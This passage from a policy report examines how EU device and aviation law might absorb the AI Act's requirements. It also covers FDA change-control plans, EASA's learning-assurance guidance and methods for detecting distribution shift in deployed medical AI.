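The Commission could then add AI requirements to device law in several ways. It would gain the power to amend Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation by delegated act, including to add requirements for "emerging risks or technologies". It could also adopt implementing acts on how to apply Annex I, or write common specifications. When using any of these powers for a high-risk AI device, it would have to take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

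Nothing in the proposal would oblige it to use them. The contrast with machinery is sharp:

| | Machinery, as adopted | Medical devices, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission add AI rules? | Yes | No, it "may" do so "where needed" |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None |
| AI Act articles covered | 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | 8 to 15 |
| Strength of the duty | The new rules must reflect these articles | The Commission must take them into account |
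| AI expertise of notified bodies | No condition carried over from the AI Act | They should meet the AI-related conditions in Article 31 |

Sweden won its case over the late rules on hormone-disrupting chemicals because the Commission had a duty to adopt them and missed the deadline. This proposal would give a government neither a duty nor a deadline to rely on. Parliament and the Council could block a weak delegated act but could not make the Commission write a strong one. On the day of the transfer, the mole checker would stop being subject to the AI Act's requirements on data, logs and oversight, and it might never be subject to them again. The legislators could fix this by copying the wording for machinery, which they agreed five months after the Commission made its proposal.

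The devices proposal is better than the machinery text in one respect, because under its recital 23, notified bodies that assess high-risk AI devices should still meet the AI Act's conditions on AI expertise. The legislators dropped those conditions for machinery. The devices proposal would also require device authorities to cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

The transfer would also affect chatbots. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Read literally, Article 2(2) would remove that duty for high-risk systems in Section B. A medical chatbot that needed assessment by a notified body would then be exempt, while a lower-risk one that needed no such assessment would still be covered.

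The proposal also interferes with Article 2(13). If devices moved to Section B before the Commission's August 2027 deadline, that article would no longer apply to them and any comparison already made would be wasted. If the reform took longer, the Commission might limit some requirements for devices in 2027, and legislators might then disapply the rest a year later.

### A device law that is itself getting looser

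Any judgment that device law is equivalent depends on which version the judge has in mind. The reform would loosen several of the checks that make the current version strong:

- Manufacturers could count published studies of a device as clinical data even if nobody had peer-reviewed them, and could more often rely on non-clinical evidence such as computer simulation.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead.
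- Notified bodies would examine fewer files for medium-risk devices and could replace visits with remote audits.
- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or public health threat.

Notified bodies would also make unannounced audits only when they had a reason, whereas they must now make at least one every five years. Dropping that rule would make it easier for a company to quietly replace its approved model with a cheaper one, as the breast implant maker did with its silicone.

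Some software would also drop to a lower risk class, which could matter more than the move to Section B. Ordinary class I software needs no notified body, so it falls outside Article 6(1). If a diagnostic tool fell from class IIa to class I, it would not be high-risk under the AI Act, and the Commission would not have to consider the Act when writing device rules for it. The manufacturer would assess its own tool under device law alone.

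MDCG has confirmed that AI tools hospitals build for their own use, known as "in-house" devices, are already not high-risk, because no notified body assesses them. The reform would let a hospital pass its tool to other hospitals where public health or patient safety justified it, and keep using it for up to ten years after a suitable commercial product appeared. A model trained on one hospital's patients could then be used at hospitals with quite different patients, without an outside check at any point.

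The Commission had reasons for loosening the rules. Its evaluation found that high costs and unpredictable assessments had made some innovative and niche devices harder to obtain, which also harms patients. The Commission estimated that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, its simplification measures had no viable alternatives. That claim is hard to accept for the transfer to Section B, since leaving devices in Section A was an obvious alternative, and legislators chose it in July.

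### Where the reform stands in December 2026

Parliament's public health committee approved revisions to the MDR and IVDR on 3 December. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The national health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December, as reported in Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had announced a vote in Parliament for December, but no plenary vote appears to have taken place by the time the ministers met.

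Parliament and the Council both seem to have kept the AI provisions in some form. The TÜV-Verband warned about exemptions from the AI Act on the day of the committee's vote. In *Medizinprodukte*, its response to the ministers, it objected to lower safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a common text, so the move to Section B could be dropped, as it was for most other product laws in May.

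### The arguments over the move

MedTech Europe, the trade association for makers of devices and laboratory tests, has argued for the transfer. It says device law already requires risk management, quality management, a technical file and an outside assessment, so a second law mostly adds paperwork and makes patients wait longer for tools that could help them. When the Commission consulted on the reform, it counted 427 submissions, of which 199 came from businesses and one from a consumer organisation.

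Device law and the AI Act do overlap, but much of the duplication can be removed without a transfer, because the AI Act already lets manufacturers merge the procedures. The regulators in MDCG strongly encouraged companies to do so. The remaining work would be what device law doesn't require, such as checking training data for bias. The transfer may also bring less relief than the industry hopes. If notified bodies still have to meet the AI Act's conditions on expertise, they will need to find the same scarce specialists.

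Notified bodies are divided. Team-NB assumed that the AI requirements would move into device law along with the devices, but the word "may" in the proposal undermines that assumption. Until the Commission acted, an assessor who thought the mole checker's training data inadequate would have to base the objection on a general requirement for safety or performance, and the company could contest the objection.

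The TÜV-Verband wants to keep independent checks but make them lighter and cheaper for manufacturers that have proved their quality. This is more constructive than simply defending its members' fees. The Commission's proposal takes a similar approach, with surveillance audits every two years instead of annually where no safety issues have arisen. However, a good record is weaker evidence for learned systems, because a company that has made reliable catheters for twenty years may know very little about training a model.

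Another objection is that device law suits learned systems badly because these systems keep changing. Stephen Gilbert, who now works on medical device regulation at the Technical University of Dresden, raised it in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2021. He and most of his co-authors then worked for Ada Health, a maker of medical software that stood to gain from easier updates. They argued that regulators still treated learned systems like devices that manufacturers seldom update. Each major retraining required new documents and a new validation. They wanted regulators to agree in advance on how a manufacturer may change its model, as American regulators had proposed, and complained that the EU had given no detail on how it would do the same. A drawback is that nobody outside the company would then check each new version before doctors use it. Gilbert and his co-authors could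 reply that requiring a fresh review for every improvement gives companies a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

### Updates approved in advance in the United States

The United States has no general federal AI law, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to deal with retraining through device law alone. It proposed pre-approving changes in a 2019 discussion paper. In February 2020 it authorised software that guides users through a heart ultrasound, along with a plan for pre-approved changes in later versions. Congress put this method into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later.

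The method is called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The guidance recommends three parts:

| Part | What it contains | For the mole checker |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain every six months on new photographs; support two more phone cameras |
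| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version | Use biopsies to confirm the labels; keep test images away from the developers; require 95% detection overall and 90% in each skin-tone group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together | Check whether gains on dark skin reduce accuracy on light skin |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any version that meets it without a new application. A version that detects only 88% of melanomas on dark skin fails the protocol, so the company cannot release it. Changes beyond the plan follow the ordinary rules and usually need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company could not use the plan to start selling the mole checker to patients for home use, because that would change its intended use.

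Congress also guarded against devices gradually drifting from what the FDA reviewed. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The comparison must be to the version that the FDA originally reviewed, so a competitor cannot rely on a later version that the FDA never examined.

The quality of a plan depends heavily on its test protocol. Suppose the company trains twelve candidate models that all fall just short of the required detection rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The company could release that model and truthfully report that it passed. A sound protocol limits the number of attempts or makes the test harder with each one. Reviewers have to check for this safeguard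 because they will not see the later results before release.

The EU has a less developed version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and the notified body assessed at the outset do not count as a substantial modification. MDCG added that they should not count as a change to the certified device under device law either, and expected future EU guidance to build on work by an international forum of device regulators. Article 43(4) would stop applying to devices moved to Section B. The Commission's reform would add a similar tool to device law, letting the manufacturer and its notified body agree on a plan "where appropriate". The plan would then be approved by a company that the manufacturer pays, rather than by a public authority as in the United States.

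The FDA's record is the best evidence that a sector regulator can write rules for learned systems without a general law to prompt it, but it also shows the limits. The final guidance came five years after the discussion paper, and much of what the FDA expects on bias and training data is in recommendations, which it enforces mainly through its power to refuse an application. The FDA has even less authority over the people who use devices. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but federal device law doesn't require them to keep the mole checker's logs or monitor how well it works on their own patients. Doctors' offices, where most people would encounter the software, don't even have to report deaths and injuries.

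## How has aviation law taken in rules for learned systems?

Aviation law has been in Section B since the AI Act entered into force in 2024, so it shows what happens when a sector body writes its own AI rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, while the AI Act was still a proposal. Most of EASA's work on the subject is still guidance or in draft, but it is more detailed than anything in EU machinery or device law.

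### The duty to take the AI Act "into account"

The AI Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law, to require the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. The original Act added this requirement to the articles on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. The EU's amending regulation added it to seven more articles, which deal with flight training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Before that, the Commission could have written rules for a learned system that spots debris on a runway without considering the AI Act, although Recital 44 describes the change as a technical correction.

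The Commission's duty to consider the Act in aviation law is much weaker than its duty to reflect the Act in machinery law by a fixed date. It has no deadline and need not adopt anything, because the duty arises only when it decides to write rules on AI. The aviation clause also omits Articles 17, 72 and 73, which the machinery clause includes. If the Commission considered the logging rule and gave reasons for leaving it out, it would probably have complied.

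The legislators wrote that Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate requirements" that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, but they put this expectation in recital 27 and did not make it a requirement. The clause itself has applied since 27 July 2026, two years before the high-risk rules for products start. It also uses the AI Act's narrower definition of a safety component, so software that only picks a fuel-saving altitude would usually not count as one.

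### Why ordinary software assurance fails for a neural network

Like the functional safety standards for machinery, aviation relies on disciplined software development instead of a failure rate. EASA describes this approach, called development assurance, in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

The main standard, DO-178C, ties the amount of work to the harm that a failure could do.

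| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a few people may die or suffer serious injury | 69 |
| C | Major: the crew's workload rises sharply and people may be hurt | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

From level C upwards, developers trace requirements to code and back, and must justify or remove any line that does not trace to a requirement. They also check whether their tests run all the code.

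Suppose a company wants approval for a camera that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilots whether the aircraft is lined up. EASA studied a similar landing aid with the Swiss company Daedalean. The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies pixel values by the model's parameters, adds up the results and repeats this for each layer. Engineers can easily trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", and a single photograph is enough to run nearly all of the code. The company could therefore pass the code coverage test without learning whether the camera finds runways in haze. That depends on the model's parameters, which engineers cannot trace to requirements, as with the forklift's camera.

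*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, calls DO-178 and similar standards insufficient because the development of learned systems starts from data more than from requirements. EASA (2026) was more cautious, writing in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a learned system's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

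### Levels of AI and a limit on their use

EASA first assigns the system a level based on how much authority it takes over from people. The landing camera could fall into any of several levels, depending on what the company lets it do.

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Presents information | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose | Suggests abandoning the landing |
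| 2A | Decides or acts, while the pilot can override everything | Continues or abandons an automatic landing |
| 2B | Shares tasks with the pilot and reassigns them in flight | A virtual co-pilot that the pilot talks to |
| 3A | Acts alone unless an alert brings in a person | A fleet of drones with one remote supervisor |
| 3B | Acts with nobody involved | A drone with no supervisor |

A company must classify a system by the most it can do and choose the higher level if in doubt. The level and the possible harm together determine how many of EASA's objectives apply.

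EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. For now it will accept components trained on labelled examples only up to software level C, and those that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. It says there are no accepted methods yet for meeting the hardest objectives at the higher levels. A landing camera that misled pilots close to the ground in fog could cause a crash, so the company could offer it only where a clear view or another instrument would expose the error. The AI Act sets no such limit, so a provider that meets Articles 8 to 15 may sell a system even if a life depends on every decision it makes.

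The 2024 guidance does not cover Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), or any model that continues to learn in service. The company must freeze the model before approval. By contrast, the strictest clauses of machinery law concern "self-evolving" systems and may not cover frozen ones.

### The operating domain

Before collecting data, the company has to write down the conditions in which the system will work, which EASA calls the operational domain. For the landing camera, these might include daylight, paved runways and visibility of at least five kilometres. The company then writes a more detailed version for the learned component, adding whatever affects the images, such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. One limit can depend on another, so the camera might need better visibility when the sun is low.

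The learned component's domain is usually narrower than the whole system's, so the system must handle conditions outside the component's domain. If the camera meets such conditions, the system should detect this, blank the runway outline and alert the pilots. EASA acknowledges that detection is fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers and much harder when they are images. An aircraft can check its altitude against a limit, but no single reading shows that a runway looks unlike those in the training photographs.

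A written domain also makes the AI Act's vaguer wording easier to apply. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data. In EASA's scheme, the data should represent the company's declared list of conditions, and a reviewer can compare the photographs with that list.

### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V. They work down the left side from broad requirements to code, then up the right side, testing the code against each layer of requirements. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W. For the landing camera, the steps would run roughly as follows:

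1. The company sets requirements for accuracy, security and the detection of unfamiliar images.
2. It collects and labels photographs, records where each came from, and keeps some aside for testing.
3. It chooses a type of model and trains it.
4. It tests the trained model, including on photographs that the developers have not used.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. It tests the converted model.
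7. It goes back over the data and the training to confirm that they covered the declared domain.
8. It tests the whole component against the requirements from the first step.

The sixth step is needed because engineers often round a model's parameters to make it smaller and faster, and the rounded model can give different answers from the one that passed the earlier test. The process also loops, so if the camera does badly in haze, the developers return to the second step to collect more photographs taken in haze.

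Checking the data against the domain can reveal gaps that a large total hides. Suppose the company distinguishes three kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five distances and six types of runway. That makes 360 combinations, and 36,000 photographs would give an average of 100 for each. But test flights cluster on fine days at a few airports, so the company may have no photographs of a short runway in haze with the sun low.

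The company must also allow for the model doing worse on new images than on its training images. If it misplaces the runway in 0.5% of training images, and its error rate on new images is estimated to be up to 0.3 percentage points higher, the safety assessment should assume 0.8%. EASA notes that such figures are averages, so the rate in haze could be well above 0.8%. It also concedes that connecting them to the probabilities in a safety analysis is still difficult, particularly for very rare failures.

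### Explanations and monitoring

EASA distinguishes between groups of people who need to understand a learned system. A pilot on final approach has a few seconds and needs to know whether to trust the model's runway outline. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators have more time and need to find out why the model placed it there. The company therefore has to plan what the system will record for safety monitoring and investigations.

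Before the system enters service, the company sets the measures, target values, thresholds and review periods for monitoring it. It might expect the camera to lose sight of the runway in no more than 1% of approaches to each airport. If the rate rose to 3% at one airport after workers resurfaced the runway, the company would have to find out why. Aviation law already requires companies that hold design approvals to collect and investigate reports of faults, and it allows EASA to order every operator of an aircraft type to correct an unsafe condition.

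EASA accepts that a company may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective on learning and explanation, and lets it compensate by other means, such as a conventional system that checks the model's output. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable and wants AI to meet the same certification standards as everything else, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's formal position is similar, since it requires the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. They disagree over whether partial evidence and a backup can show that the risk is no higher, and the limit at level C makes EASA's answer easier to defend.

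### How far the rules have got

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed turning part of its guidance into rules, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA adopts these specifications itself. They do not bind companies as a regulation does, but a company that departs from them must show EASA another way to reach the same level of safety.

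The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI will come later, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA's paper for the September conference does not mention a second proposal among its recent work. According to EASA's plan for the full task, the affected rules include those on pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic.

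Guidance on the excluded systems is further behind. In June 2026, EASA published a draft third edition of its concept paper, which explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, is writing an industry standard for learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. If EASA accepted the finished text as a way to comply, it could do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In 2024 EASA described the standard as in development, and its September 2026 paper does not mention a finished version. Until EASA accepts a finished standard, each applicant has to agree its methods with the regulator.

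The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has set similar limits, although the US has no general AI law. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. The roadmap contains principles and plans but no binding requirements. The resemblance suggests that the FAA and EASA were both responding mainly to the engineering problem. But EASA took its questions on ethics from general EU guidelines on AI published in 2019, and might not have asked them otherwise.

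Actual approvals are harder to find. EASA wrote in 2023 that it was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a novel design. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the framework would allow a first Level 1 approval in 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper reports no such approval. The W-shaped process has been tried in case studies, but no component that passed it is yet known to have years of safe service.

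### How much of the AI Act does aviation cover?

On paper, EASA's guidance and existing aviation law together cover most of the AI Act's list for product components.

| AI Act rule | Covered in aviation? |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Yes for safety; only partly for fundamental rights |
| Article 10, data | Yes, in more detail than the Act, but bias only where it affects safety |
| Articles 11 and 12, technical file and logs | Yes |
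| Article 13, information for users | Yes |
| Article 14, human oversight | Yes for Levels 1 and 2, with training to stop users losing their skills |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes, with accuracy tied to the possible harm |
| Article 17, quality management | Mostly, through EASA's approval of design and production companies |
| Articles 72 and 73, monitoring and incident reports | Yes, through existing law and EASA's guidance |
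| Article 26, deployer's duties | Mostly, because airlines need certificates and must train their crews |
| Article 77, access for rights authorities | No |

Aviation law's biggest advantage is on accuracy, for which Article 15 gives no number. In aircraft design, the worse a failure is, the rarer it must be. For large aircraft, a major failure should normally occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. EASA wants companies to include the model's measured performance when calculating failure rates, so they cannot simply choose a convenient accuracy threshold.

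Airlines are also regulated as closely as aircraft manufacturers, so the loss of the AI Act's deployer duties matters less for them than for warehouses. An airline that bought the landing camera would already have to train its pilots, maintain the equipment and report safety problems.

The main gap in aviation's rules is the protection of fundamental rights. EASA tells companies to avoid unfair bias only where it "could have a negative impact on performance and safety". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links this objective to Article 10 of the AI Act, but Article 10 also covers bias that leads to discrimination without endangering anyone. Suppose a virtual co-pilot often misheard pilots with a particular accent. EASA's objective would apply if the system misinterpreted their instructions. But if it only asked them to repeat themselves, and the airline counted the repetitions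 in their appraisals, the pilots could suffer without any loss of safety. EASA says that some of these questions fall outside its remit and belong to other authorities. Under Section B, however, those authorities do not get the access to documents that Article 77 would otherwise give them.

### Is aviation a good model for other sectors?

EASA has been slow: five years after its first guidance, it has no final rules on AI and has excluded the systems that raise the hardest questions. The AI Act is hardly quicker, since the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and its rules for products start in August 2028. The effects of delay matter more than its length. An aircraft system cannot fly until the authority approves it, so delay mostly hurts the company that wants to sell it and any passengers it would have made safer. Forklifts, however, stay on sale while the machinery rules are delayed,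 which puts warehouse workers at risk.

Aviation also has few manufacturers and expensive products. EASA can develop its methods with Boeing or Daedalean, and a company can spread the cost of a long approval over aircraft that sell for millions. A toymaker could not work through a 283-page concept paper for a ride-on car, and no authority could meet every toymaker. But a toymaker could still use parts of the method at little expense. It could write down the conditions in which its camera works, check its photographs against them, and test the model again after shrinking it to fit the toy's chip.

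The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a more serious objection. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS contained no machine learning, and the code did what its designers had specified. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, and Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without fully reassessing it. EASA had also accepted the aircraft.

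Learning assurance would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the mistakes lay in the safety assessment on which the rest of the process depends. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C. EASA's limit on learned components relies on the same kind of judgment, so a company that underestimates the harm could use a neural network where the limit should rule it out. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and override the software within seconds. EASA's Levels 1 and 2 depend on similar assumptions, although EASA's September paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

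The AI Act would not have covered MCAS, which followed rules written by people, although the Act's supporters could argue that the crashes show the danger of leaving everything to one sector regulator. Had aviation been in Section A, the sector's own assessors would have done the extra AI checks. The reviewers lacked independence and competence, and a sector that takes over AI rules needs reviewers who can challenge the manufacturer's estimate of the harm. In March 2019 that challenge came from foreign regulators, when China and then EASA grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

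## Can sector bodies detect and limit distribution shift?

EASA expects a company to list the conditions in which its learned system will operate and to test it under those conditions. Conditions can change after approval, for example when an airport resurfaces a runway or a hospital buys new scanners. A sector body that replaces the AI Act's rules with its own therefore needs a way to detect when a system no longer performs as it did in its tests. Most of the evidence on whether sector bodies can do this comes from American medical devices, because the FDA publishes its authorisations, recalls and incident reports.

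### What can shift

Distribution shift can affect three things, and some changes are much easier to notice than others.

| What changes | Usual name | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | The forklift's camera meets white hooded suits, which its training images did not include | Comparing new images with the old ones |
| How common the condition is | Prevalence shift | A mole checker moves from a hospital skin clinic to family doctors, whose patients seldom have melanoma | A change in how often the program raises an alarm |
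| The relation between input and outcome | Concept drift | Pathologists redefine melanoma, so the same photograph now needs a different answer | Only the true diagnoses |

Prevalence shift is the least intuitive kind, because a program can become much less useful while treating every photograph as before. Suppose a mole checker detects 90% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless moles (its specificity). At the skin clinic, 100 of every 1,000 patients have melanoma. The program correctly flags 90 of them and falsely flags 90 of the other 900, so 50% of its alarms are correct. Among the family doctors' patients, only 10 in every 1,000 have melanoma. The program correctly flags 9 of them and falsely flags 99 of the other 990, so about 8% of its alarms are correct.

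In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the condition, the share of alarms that are correct is:

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Family doctors who acted on every alarm would refer 11 healthy patients for each one with cancer. Some would presumably start to ignore the alarms.

The effect is just as strong in real products. The American company Anumana sells software that screens ordinary electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a January 2026 study, 8% of the patients had the condition and 30.5% of the alarms were correct. The published figures imply that sensitivity and specificity were both a little under 85%. In a population where 2% had the condition, only about 9% of the same software's alarms would be correct.

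### Why testing before sale cannot settle the matter

The figure of 3,000 clean trials to show that a camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 comes from the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system that fails with a small probability *p* passes all *n* trials with a probability of about e^(−*pn*), which is 5% when *pn* is about 3.

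For common failures this is good enough. Showing that a system meets a target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the boundary between performance levels d and e for machinery, would take about 30 million hours without a failure. The warehouse fleet of 40 trucks, each running 2,000 hours a year, would need 375 years. A manufacturer that tested 1,000 trucks would need 15 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the hours required to about 47 million.

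The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. Thirty million hours in bright warehouses would prove very little about the misty cold store. The trials must be independent too, so 10,000 video frames of one worker count for little more than one trial. If the developers retrain the model, it becomes a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. Tests before sale can show that a camera does not fail often in the conditions its maker thought of. Sector bodies have to deal with the remaining risk by limiting where the system operates and monitoring it in use.

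### Writing down where the system works

EASA's learning assurance starts from an operating domain. Medical device law has a looser version, the intended purpose, which names the patients and conditions a product is for. A domain limits distribution shift only if it specifies the factors that affect the model's performance, and these can be surprisingly fine details.

Breast screening is a good example. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), a team that included Google researchers, tested Google's program for reading mammograms in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The program worked about equally well on machines from three manufacturers, but on a newer Hologic model it recalled 10.9% of women for further checks, compared with 6.3% on the older one. A domain defined as "Hologic machines" would have covered both models. *AI performance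 varies considerably across mammography devices*, an August 2026 study of three imaging devices, found that setting a separate alarm threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

Hospitals cannot check whether they are using a device within its domain if nobody has described that domain. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, note that the manufacturers of most AI devices on the American market do not disclose the make-up of the population on which they tested them. They favour a label like the one on food packaging. If it showed that the company had tested its device on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor in California would know to be careful when using it on young black women. A label would not help much with differences in prevalence, because "adults with a suspicious mole"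 describes both the clinic's patients and the family doctors' patients.

### Testing on outside data

Models usually perform worse on outside data, meaning data from places or periods not used in training. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review from October 2025, covered six models tested on both internal and outside data. All six performed somewhat worse on the outside data, and the largest falls were often in specificity. One, a fracture-detection program, was trained on younger patients and raised many more false alarms with older ones. Six is a small sample, but the results of larger reviews are similar.

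Google's mammography program had unusually thorough outside testing. Kelly and colleagues ran it on past scans of 115,973 women from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It detected 54% of cancers, including those found up to 39 months later, while the first human reader detected 44%, but it gave slightly more false alarms than the reader did.

The team then ran the program at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it influence any woman's care. They had set its alarm threshold using scans from 2016. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The program still ranked scans by risk as accurately as before, but the threshold was wrong after seven years of change. The team raised it, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Outside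 data from five services had not prevented the problem, but the two-week on-site trial revealed it.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated only three for effects on patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The count of 34 understates how much testing is done, since companies also submit unregistered studies. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%).

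### Drift detectors

A drift detector compares a model's recent inputs or outputs with a reference set and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. A major advantage is that it does not require the correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that true outcomes in medicine are often late, costly or missing.

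The largest experiment on real images in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group had taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average accuracy of a program that checked them for 14 conditions hardly changed during the first wave, so monitoring that figure alone would have revealed nothing unusual. A detector that combined the images with the program's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

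Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially to see how large a shift had to be before the detector caught it. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector caught a rise in the share of men only when it reached 40%, and with 500 images it never did. A small hospital can take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays.

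The choice of detector matters just as much. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several common detectors on tabular data, counting false alarms over 30 days without drift. One simple statistical test gave few false alarms and caught drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. Another, from the family of tests that Kore and colleagues used on X-rays, caught almost no drift at its default settings. A sector rule that required only "a drift detector" would let a company install the second test.

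Detectors can also give too many alarms. Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients will end up in hospital. If staff tested every input daily at the usual 5% significance level, they would get 2.4 false alarms a day on average and would soon stop reading them. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring caught a real change in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. The test had little weight in the model, so the change did little harm.

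Since many shifts are harmless, some researchers try to detect only the damaging ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between models. Roughly, if models that agreed on the old data disagree on new data, their predictions on the new data are probably unreliable. In their tests, which included a large hospital dataset, the method gave few false alarms for harmless shifts.

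A company can detect prevalence shift from its tool's alarm rate. The mole checker raises an alarm for 18% of patients at the skin clinic and 10.8% of family doctors' patients. If its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, subtracting the 10% false alarm rate from 10.8% and dividing by 0.8 (sensitivity minus the false alarm rate) shows that 1% of the family doctors' patients have melanoma. A company that logged alarms could therefore warn family doctors that most alarms would be false. This method cannot detect a change in how pathologists define melanoma, because the photographs and the alarms stay the same.

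### Monitoring by the people who use the system

Some hospitals already monitor their own programs closely. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself, more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily alerts for technical failures, weekly checks for unusual inputs such as a new scanner model, and a yearly review with the doctors. The clinic learned from weekly counts, rather than from a patient injury or a doctor's complaint, that two algorithms had silently stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the program.

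Most hospitals lack that kind of team, and some would have to buy the service. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a commercial monitoring platform on two chest X-ray programs at two NHS trusts, using past X-rays. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the platform. The programs' outputs stayed mostly stable, but at one trust radiology staff accepted the programs' answers more and more often over three months, which the researchers read as growing automation bias. This is weak evidence because few people took part, but it suggests that monitoring should cover the human reviewers as well as the model.

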